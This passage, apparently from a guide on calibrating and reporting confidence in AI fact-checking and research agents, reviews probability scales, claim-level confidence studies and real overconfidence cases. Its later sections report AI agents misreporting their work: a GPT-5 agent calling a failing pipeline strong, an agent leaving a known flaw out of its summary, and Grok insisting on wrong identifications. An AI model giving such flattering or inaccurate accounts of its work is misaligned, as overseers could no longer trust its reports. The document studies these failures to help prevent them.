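The cases that get settled may not be typical. Suppose an agent makes 100 findings with 90% confidence and 90 are right. If 20% of the right findings are later confirmed but 60% of the wrong ones are discovered, because people complain about false accusations, the record will contain 18 right findings and 6 wrong ones. The agent will appear to be right only 75% of the time, although its stated confidence was accurate. If wrong findings are settled less often than right ones, the agent will look more accurate than it is. It is safer to pick findings at random, including some the agent called unresolved, and have human investigators spend extra time settling as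 many as they can.

Old cases are easier to collect, but the model may have learned their outcomes during training, and its search tool may return articles written after the cases were settled. The evaluator should use cases from after the model's training data ends and block pages that reveal the answer.

Reference answers can also be wrong. The article on Humanity's Last Exam describes an outside review from July 2025 suggesting that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If 10% of the reference answers in a test are wrong, an agent that is right 90% of the time will score only about 81%.

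Another option is to create cases with a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex analyse 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, 100 times each. They also ran it 100 times on versions with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any real relationship between columns. A single run on the original data could produce a "yes" for any of the 11 questions, but there were only five for which the agent both leaned towards "yes" on average and responded clearly differently to the shuffled data.

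The team also asked a supervising agent to predict how often a new run would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at only 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Asking an agent to judge the stability of its conclusion was therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the agent. The shuffled data can also reveal some errors that the agent makes on every run.

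An evaluator could make similar tests for a fact-checking agent by attaching false captions to videos whose dates and places are well established. An agent that often confirms these captions with 95% confidence is clearly overconfident. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the agent's confidence is justified, because someone who deliberately fakes a video may do it better than the evaluator.

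A perfect record on a few settled cases can't justify high confidence. If an agent has been right on all 20 findings it reported with 95% confidence, its error rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. It would need about 60 such findings in a row without an error to show that it is right at least 95% of the time.

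## Writing the finding and its confidence

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead if the reader understands it differently from the agent. The probabilities of the four links in the depot claim multiply to 0.82. An agent could report this as "82%", "very likely" or "likely, with moderate confidence", and each would give readers a different idea of how sure the agent is.

### The main reporting scales

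Several organisations have fixed scales for turning probabilities into words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees all US intelligence agencies and sets their scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets out the British "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses terms defined in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). It was still using them in 2021.

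| ODNI | PHIA | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
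| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An American intelligence analyst would call the depot claim "very likely", a British one "highly likely" and a climate scientist only "likely". A claim with a 60% probability is "likely" on both intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The British scale also has gaps, so 78% has no term, although PHIA gives most of the limits as approximate. An agent that uses such a term should therefore name the scale or give the probability range beside the term.

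Airwars, a non-profit that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, grades reports by the kind of evidence behind them:

- **Confirmed:** one of the warring parties has accepted responsibility.
- **Fair:** two or more credible sources reported the harm, and a party to the conflict was active nearby.
- **Weak:** only one source reported it.
- **Contested:** sources disagree about who was responsible.
- **Discounted:** the dead were probably fighters, or someone else was probably responsible.

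Readers can check these grades more easily than a probability, but the grades share the weaknesses of the "two independent sources" rule. If the depot strike had killed civilians and every report had come from one account, the grade would be "weak" however good the video was.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

A probability tells the reader how likely a claim is to be true. Analytic confidence is a separate judgement of how solid the basis for that probability is. PHIA has analysts rate it as high, moderate or low, based on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. IPCC authors choose from five confidence levels, depending on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to interpret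 these levels as probabilities.

Two claims can have the same probability and still justify different decisions. Suppose claims A and B both have a probability of 0.82. A satellite image due tomorrow has an 80% chance of raising A to 0.97 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.22. The best remaining source for B could move it only to 0.80 or 0.84. An editor who needs 0.95 should wait a day before deciding about A, but has nothing to gain by waiting to decide about B.

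The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2018 that analysts divide analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much new information could change it. A and B in the example differ in the third part. In their survey experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, so a single word such as "moderate" leaves out information readers would use.

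An agent can express the range of reasonable opinion in numbers. Suppose it thinks a reasonable probability for the date link could be from 0.90 to 0.97, and for the weapon link from 0.85 to 0.97. With the other two links unchanged, the probability of the whole claim could be from 0.70 to 0.86.

People often mix up likelihood and confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the US directive did not define confidence levels, and analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. In research published in 2023, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel tested how 41 intelligence analysts and a larger group of non-experts understood such terms. Changing the confidence level mostly shifted people's estimate of the probability, whereas a higher level should narrow the range of probabilities they consider plausible.

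ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, but the IPCC allows it. *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC's 2021 overview of climate science, says that precipitation over land "has likely increased since 1950" and ends the sentence with "medium confidence". A reader could easily take this to mean that the increase is less than likely. ODNI's rule is safer for an agent, especially if the next sentence gives the reasons for the confidence level.

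An agent also should not use a middling probability to express ignorance. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against using "about as likely as not" this way. If an agent has not investigated who fired the missile, it should say so instead of reporting a 50% chance that force X fired it.

### Words or numbers

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 on how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from IPCC reports that used terms such as "very likely". People generally thought the terms meant probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" as weaker than it was. Adding the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. The pattern was similar across languages.

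Words also make probabilities harder to combine. Mandel, Dhami, Tran and Irwin (2021) had people average and multiply probabilities in four experiments, and people were more accurate with numbers than with words. If an agent reports that each of four links in a chain of inferences is "very likely" in ODNI's sense, each link's probability could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. Their product could then be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.81, or from "unlikely" to "very likely".

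People usually object to numbers because they suggest false precision. PHIA says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. The same objection applies to the depot figure, because some of the likelihood ratios behind it are rough estimates. When there is enough information, however, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range such as 90–95% without a verbal term.

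Friedman, Zeckhauser and three colleagues tested the objection that the extra detail in numerical forecasts is meaningless in 2018, using 888,328 forecasts of world events. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which is strong evidence that people can make useful distinctions within a category such as "very likely". It does not show that every agent can. If an agent has never compared its estimates with results, they may not be reliable to the nearest percentage point.

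Even accurate numbers could affect people badly. Friedman, Zeckhauser and Jennifer Lerner tested this in 2017 in experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, contrary to what critics of numbers had expected. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. This overconfidence is a reason to check and correct an agent's numerical estimates, not to replace them with words.

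For the depot, "82.3%" would be too precise, but "82%, with a reasonable range of 70% to 86%" shows how rough the estimate is. "Very likely" would hide that the probability might be below 80%. It would also cover both 81% and 94%, although the odds at 94% are nearly four times as high.

### What readers think a model knows

A clear confidence figure may not be enough if the surrounding text sounds more certain. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these ratings with the models' internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models gave to their answers.

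People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their judgments were also a less reliable guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence was. Rewording the explanations to reflect that internal confidence reduced both problems. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

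The models are now old, and people judged answers to short questions rather than full investigations. The effect of length is still a concern because research agents often write long reports. Ten pages on the depot video might persuade a reader more than one page, even if both give the same evidence and the same 82% confidence.

Rewording also helps only to the extent that the agent's stated confidence is accurate. If an agent is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, making its prose sound 95% sure will mislead readers more. A harness should correct the agent's confidence before having the agent write the explanation.

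### Confidence for single claims

A report on the depot might contain dozens of statements, and one overall figure can't show a reader which of them to check. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, give a separate confidence to each claim in a model's answer. Their system, published in August, works in four steps:

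1. **Extract.** A model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own.
2. **Verify.** A model judges how likely each claim is to be true.
3. **Compare.** The system can also ask the original question several times and count how often each claim reappears.
4. **Calibrate.** It corrects the resulting confidence using past cases, by Platt or temperature scaling.

The confidence before correction is:

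α × (share of answers containing the claim) + (1 − α) × (verifier's score)

A claim that appears in four of five answers and gets 0.60 from the verifier has a combined score of 0.70 when α is 0.5. An answer typically contains about four claims, so the basic version needs around six model calls instead of one.

Abbasli and colleagues tested the system on ordinary trivia and on questions designed around common misconceptions and false premises. These are the results for GPT-4o, an older model:

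| Method | Trivia ECE | Trivia AUROC | Misconceptions ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, whole answer | 0.096 | 0.765 | 0.118 |
| Cross-examination of the answer | 0.171 | 0.747 | 0.112 |
| Confidence for each claim | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.412 |

On trivia, the system was worse than both alternatives at separating right from wrong, even though its ECE looks almost perfect. Readers need that separation to decide which claims to check. The system also failed badly on the misconceptions, because GPT-4o was confident in the same false claims it was supposed to judge. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that such questions require cross-examination or outside evidence.

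The results also varied by model. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the system was less well calibrated than the model's own uncorrected confidence, with an ECE of 0.200 compared with 0.046. Extraction adds further errors, which a manual check of 50 examples found in roughly one claim in ten.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, April 2026) applies the idea to whole research reports. Its system plans the sections, searches for material on each, and adds a score from 0 to 10 to individual claims. A trained part of the search model produces the scores, which rise or fall as the model finds new evidence.

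The score measures how well the evidence supports a claim. It isn't meant as the probability that the claim is true, so a 7 doesn't mean 70%, and an agent can't compare it with a standard of proof. On a set of difficult search questions, the calibration error was 0.34, only slightly better than the 0.36 of the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The reports scored 34.1 for quality on a public benchmark, well below the best score of 48.9, which went to Google's research agent.

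An example report on three investors suggests that the scores are hard to interpret. The model raised its confidence from 3 to 8 after reading a single sentence that listed one investor's principles. Yuan and colleagues define scores above 6 as high, but they call a statement about the same investor's Apple shares a high-confidence claim when its score in the report is 6. They also say the system increases users' trust, but their main experiments measure calibration and report quality, not trust. More trust would not be an improvement if the scores were still this inaccurate.

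In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to add a confidence score to every sentence it writes about a chest X-ray. They used a logarithmic penalty but trained only the part of the output that states the confidence, so the model could not improve its score by deliberately writing wrong findings.

For individual sentences, the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.24 and the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The researchers then tried removing sentences with low scores:

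| Sentences kept | Number | Share supported by the reference report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42% |
| Score of 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| Score of 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| Score of 10 | 53 | 64% |

Filtering made the remaining text more accurate, but it also discarded many correct findings. Even sentences with the highest score were right only about two thirds of the time. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for a doctor to review instead of deleting them. A fact-checking agent should also flag doubtful sentences instead of deleting them, because the one it is least sure of may be the one that would overturn its conclusion.

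Scores for single claims can also make a chain of inferences look stronger than it is. If a report marks the four depot links as 95%, 96%, 95% and 95%, readers may assume the conclusion is about 95% certain too. The harness should calculate the conclusion's confidence and display it separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly ask IPCC authors to evaluate and report certainty separately for any finding that depends on other findings.

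### A model finding for the depot video

ODNI tells analysts to put the main message first, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and name the signs that would change their judgement. The table applies this to the depot video and shows an overconfident version beside it:

| | Model finding | Overconfident version |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | Unresolved. The video probably shows a strike by force X on the depot on 3 May, but the evidence does not meet the 95% standard. | Confirmed: force X struck the depot on 3 May. |
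| **Probability** | 82%, with a reasonable range of 70% to 86%. | 95%. |
| **Analytic confidence** | Moderate. Several features of the landscape support the location, but the evidence for the date and weapon is less solid. I have too few settled cases to check my accuracy on claims like this. | High. I verified all four parts of the claim. |
| **Weakest links** | The date, because I could have missed an earlier copy. The weapon, because I am assuming that force Y has not captured any of these missiles. | None given. |
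| **What I searched** | Two reverse image search engines, using four still frames, and the archives of six local channels from 1 April to 3 May. I found no copy from before 3 May. In a trial, this method found earlier copies of 12 out of 20 clips that had them. Three accounts posted the video, but all the posts trace back to one of them. | An extensive search found no earlier copies, and multiple sources agree. |
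| **Why I stopped** | I completed the planned searches, and no search still open to me could settle enough links. Even certainty about the date would raise the total only to 87%. | The evidence is conclusive. |
| **What would change this** | A reliably dated copy from before 3 May would refute the claim. Proof that force Y has fired the same missile would undermine the attribution to force X. The original camera file could strengthen the first three links at once. | None given. |

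The evidence partly supports much of the overconfident version. The agent did find no earlier copies, and three accounts did post the same clip. But the reader can't tell that the search missed 40% of known copies in a trial, or that the three posts amount to one source. The 95% is the probability of one link in the reasoning, not of the whole claim. The verdict also replaces a claim about the video with one about the strike, and the reader can't tell from "confirmed" that anyone had to make a judgement.

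The model finding has a weakness too, because some people will read only the verdict. "Unresolved" on its own might suggest that the evidence is evenly balanced. ODNI warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and an agent could use "unresolved" in exactly that way. If there is room for only one sentence, it should include both the probability and the standard:

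> There is about an 82% chance that this video shows a strike by force X on the depot on 3 May, which is below the 95% needed to report it as established.

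## Cases of conclusions drawn too early or stated too firmly

The overconfident finding about the depot video is invented, but people and AI systems have made similar mistakes in real cases. Some settled on an answer too early, others reported a conclusion more firmly than their own evidence allowed, and many did both.

### A fingerprint from the Madrid bombings

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent the FBI a digital image of it. The FBI's computer system compared it with the prints of tens of millions of people and returned a list of the closest matches. On 19 March, FBI examiners concluded that the print belonged to a man on that list, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield.

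The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reports that FBI agents then watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, which let them hold him without charging him with a crime. To get the warrant, they told a judge that the match was a "100% identification". According to an opinion column in Free Press (2006), the FBI's rules required that level of certainty, and a single difference between two prints was enough to rule out a match.

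The Inspector General called the differences between the blurred print and Mayfield's "important", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006). The examiners explained them away, for instance by attributing one mismatched area to a second touch. They also began to see details in the blurred print that only Mayfield's print contained.

The similarity was real, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed. If one person in ten million had a print this close to the one on the bag, a search of 40 million people would turn up about four such prints by chance, even if the bomber's print was not in the system.

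On 13 April, the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend the match instead of re-examining the print. By then the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One of them later admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical about a suspect without that background.

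Other experts had confirmed the match, but the FBI's own checkers knew what their colleague had concluded. A court-appointed expert also agreed with the FBI on 19 May, the same day the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI then withdrew its identification and apologised.

FBI officials initially blamed the poor quality of the print (OODA Loop, 2004). The Inspector General later rejected image quality as a cause and listed the failure to re-examine the print after the Spanish result as one of the main causes.

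Treating the Spanish result as evidence would probably have caught the error. Suppose a competent laboratory confirms 95% of correct matches and 5% of wrong ones. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 1/19, which would lower even a 99% probability to about 84%. But no result can lower a probability of exactly 100%, because its odds are infinite.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

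In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the US-led invasion in 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

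In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been wrong in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

Nearly everything the agencies knew about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. German intelligence handled him and gave American officers almost no access. A second defector seemed to support his account. The US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this man was also a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his reports, so analysts still used them in the estimate.

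The evidence for chemical weapons included satellite images that seemed to show growing activity at suspected sites. The analysts did not realise that the satellites had begun to photograph these sites more often. If trucks appear on two of the ten days photographed one month and on four of the 20 days photographed the next, sightings have doubled, but the trucks may be there no more often than before.

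The commission also found that analysts had effectively reversed the burden of proof. They assumed that Iraq had the weapons and looked for evidence that it did not. When they found contrary evidence, they tended to attribute it to Iraqi deception.

Deception was a reasonable hypothesis, since Iraq had hidden weapons before. But the analysts gave too little weight to the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and still behaved as if it had something to hide. Iraqi officials would probably have been evasive in that case too, so their evasiveness would have been only weak evidence of weapons.

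If analysts had traced each report to its source and checked whether anyone had lost confidence in that source, they would have seen that the case that Iraq had biological weapons was weak. This would not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. In 2002, analysts might have done better to call the question unresolved, or to say that Iraq probably had some weapons but that the evidence was thin and old.

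### The student whom internet users accused

On 18 April 2013, three days after the Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI published photographs of two suspects it had not identified. Users of Reddit and Twitter suggested that one of them was Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. They pointed to a resemblance, his disappearance, and a former classmate who thought she recognised him.

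That night, a Twitter user wrote that the Boston police had named two suspects over their radio, "Mike Mulugeta" and Sunil Tripathi. Many people, including journalists, repeated this as fact. Within hours, the authorities identified the real bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Searchers found Tripathi's body in a river a few days later, and he had probably died before the bombing.

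The journalist Alexis Madrigal traced the rumour for *The Atlantic* and found no recording in which the police said Tripathi's name. An officer had spelled out the surname "Mulugeta", apparently in connection with something else, and added "M as in Mike". Listeners took "Mike" for a first name.

Anyone who repeated the claim about what the police had said could have asked for the recording first. Thousands of posts agreed, but they all relied on that claim. The only other evidence was that the student looked like the suspect and was missing. This was weak support, because very few missing students are bombers.

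### Chatbots that identify images wrongly

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 on how AI models handled claims that its staff were checking. Reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing their article, and again once it was online. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

Thirty-three of these came before the article appeared. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

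The other six errors came after publication, when the correct answer was available online. All the models that had been wrong about the plane window corrected themselves, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire fake. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow's central station. Grok said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched older footage from Tel Aviv and gave an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street name. These details made ChatGPT's answer look carefully researched, but opening the supposed original and comparing the buildings would have been enough to reject it.

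OpenAI and Google objected to the test because Full Fact had used developer access instead of the products most people use. Google also said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. That matters because a model that can't open a link can't access the image, but it should then report that instead of naming a street.

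Agence France-Presse (AFP) documented a similar error in August 2025. That month, one of its photographers had taken a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza. When users asked Grok about the picture, the chatbot identified the girl as Amal Hussain, in Yemen in 2018. When challenged, it replied that it relied on verified sources. It later acknowledged the mistake, but gave the same wrong answer the next day. Some people then accused a French politician of spreading disinformation by posting the picture. AFP's record of the photograph, with its date and place, would have settled the question.

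Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives four examples of an AI summary repeating the false claim that was circulating with a clip. According to Google, the image search had found posts that combined the clip with the false claim, and the summary drew on those posts.

### An AI summary printed as a quotation

In 2026, the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as saying something he had never said. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the words came from an AI-generated summary of his views.

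Even a fair summary of a politician's views can be useless as evidence of his exact words. Quotation marks mean that he said precisely those words, so someone at the newspaper needed to find them in a recording, a transcript or a statement from his office before printing them. An agent that passes summaries to a human writer can make misquotation less likely by marking direct quotations and linking each to its source.

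### Research agents that misjudged their own work

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave AI agents the data and existing methods from five published papers and asked them to invent better methods. In one task, an agent using GPT-5 had to improve how a simulated robot learns from past experience. The score was the robot's average return, where return is the total reward it collects. The baseline, an existing method, scored 3,395.

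More than 7,000 messages into one run, the agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state". Its average return at that point was about 17, or 0.5% of the baseline. Its earlier predictions that returns would "improve substantially" had each followed a code change or a job launch, not a test result.

The agent was trying to generate artificial experience for the robot to learn from, but the logs showed at every checkpoint that the run had generated none. The final score was about 71, and the baseline was still almost 50 times higher. The agent would have seen the problem immediately if it had compared the latest score with the baseline before describing the state of the work.

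In another *ResearchGym* run, Claude Opus 4.5 was waiting for a model to finish training. The log file had stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked it at least six times that evening and noted that the time had not changed, but it decided that the computer was probably just slow to write to the file, when in fact the training had crashed. Like the FBI examiners, the agent noticed the contrary evidence and found a harmless explanation for it. It could have tested this explanation by checking whether the program was still making progress.

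*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 runs in which agents attempted whole research projects, from the first idea to a finished report. One agent, using Qwen3.7-Max, stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and described what would disprove it, but had run no experiments. It said it was stopping and was "ready for your next instruction".

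The agent was supposed to work alone, so no instruction was coming. It may have mistaken the task for a conversation. It honestly reported how little it had done, so its only error was stopping too early. The harness could have caught this by checking for a finished report before letting the run end.

Another agent in the same collection compared a simple model with a neural network for predicting how much heating and cooling a building needs. It opened its report's summary by claiming that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained about 8% of the variation in the data, although the agent itself had noted that more than 60% was typical.

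In its own review of the report, the agent wrote that the neural network was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but it then left the summary unchanged. Retraining the network or adding a simple comparison would have taken about one line of code. If it did neither, the agent could still have moved the warning into the summary.

### Errors of stopping and errors of reporting

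The two kinds of error need different remedies, so it helps to separate them:

| Case | Error of stopping | Error of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Mayfield | No new examination after the Spanish result | Called the match certain |
| Iraq | Sources not properly checked | Stated assumptions with high confidence |
| Tripathi | Nobody asked for the recording | Repeated a rumour as fact |
| Glasgow video | Supposed original not compared | Gave a false source and street |
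| Poilievre | Original words not found | Printed a summary as a quotation |
| Robot learning | None, as the agent kept working | Called a failing method strong |
| Four-turn run | Ended before any experiment | None |
| Heating and cooling | Skipped a simple fix | Left a known flaw out of the summary |

The agent that took an empty page of search results as proof that a mutation did not exist also made both errors.

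A harness can often detect a reporting error from the agent's own files. Fei and colleagues point out that these files usually already contain the evidence against a false claim, but nobody compares the claim with that evidence. The harness could require every number in a summary to match a result file, or block a report if the agent wrote in its review that the main finding is uninterpretable.

Stopping too early is harder to detect this way, because the files don't contain the evidence the agent failed to gather. If an agent never considers a second explanation, no record will contradict its report. Completion criteria and auditors are better suited to catching these errors.

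An AI judge found that in 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected, and that in 54.9% it stopped looking for relevant literature too early. Many reports would probably improve if the agent acted on the problems it had already found. But the judge could miss failures or report false ones. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, it found 81% of the failures the experts found, and the experts agreed with 85% of the failures it reported. Fei and colleagues do not give its accuracy for each kind of failure. The agents also worked under limits on time and tokens, which may have caused some of them to stop early.

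### Why these cases can't give error rates

We can't turn Full Fact's 39 errors into a percentage without knowing how many questions its reporters asked. If the 33 errors before publication came from 40 questions, at least one model was wrong on more than 80% of them. If they came from 400, the figure is about 8%.

Counting an error whenever any model makes one also makes errors look more common than they are in a typical answer, just as repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely.

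Chatbots look better in tests with a fixed set of questions. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporter Huo Jingnan and researchers from NewsGuard, which rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

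Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which the charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. In a first analysis of 22 questions, many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But some models presented old information as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country.

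These results are compatible with the list of 39 errors, because an agent may do well on one kind of question and badly on another. Most of the errors concerned images and videos that had just begun to circulate, while the fixed questions covered facts and policies that much more had been written about.

The research cases have a similar limitation. The *ResearchGym* agent beat the baseline in one of its 15 main runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. The run with the "strong" pipeline came from a side experiment in which the agent received a hint, so it is not among those 15. Garikaparthi and colleagues report milder overconfidence in many runs but give no count. Measurements across all of an agent's answers, such as those showing that coding agents are overconfident on average, are better evidence of how common the problem is.

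The human cases are famous because someone discovered the truth, and a list like this one can't include errors that nobody discovered. If the Spanish police had not matched the print to Daoud, the court's own expert would have supported the case against Mayfield, and the error might never have come out.

Investigators who already know the right answer can also easily overestimate how much a missing check would have helped, and both the Inspector General and the Silberman–Robb commission knew it when they looked for mistakes. Intelligence agencies sometimes rely on one source they can't question and turn out to be right, and examiners sometimes defend a correct match against a laboratory that is wrong. To find out how useful a check is, investigators would have to apply it to a random sample of cases, including successful ones, and count how often it stops a false conclusion and how often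 it delays a true one.
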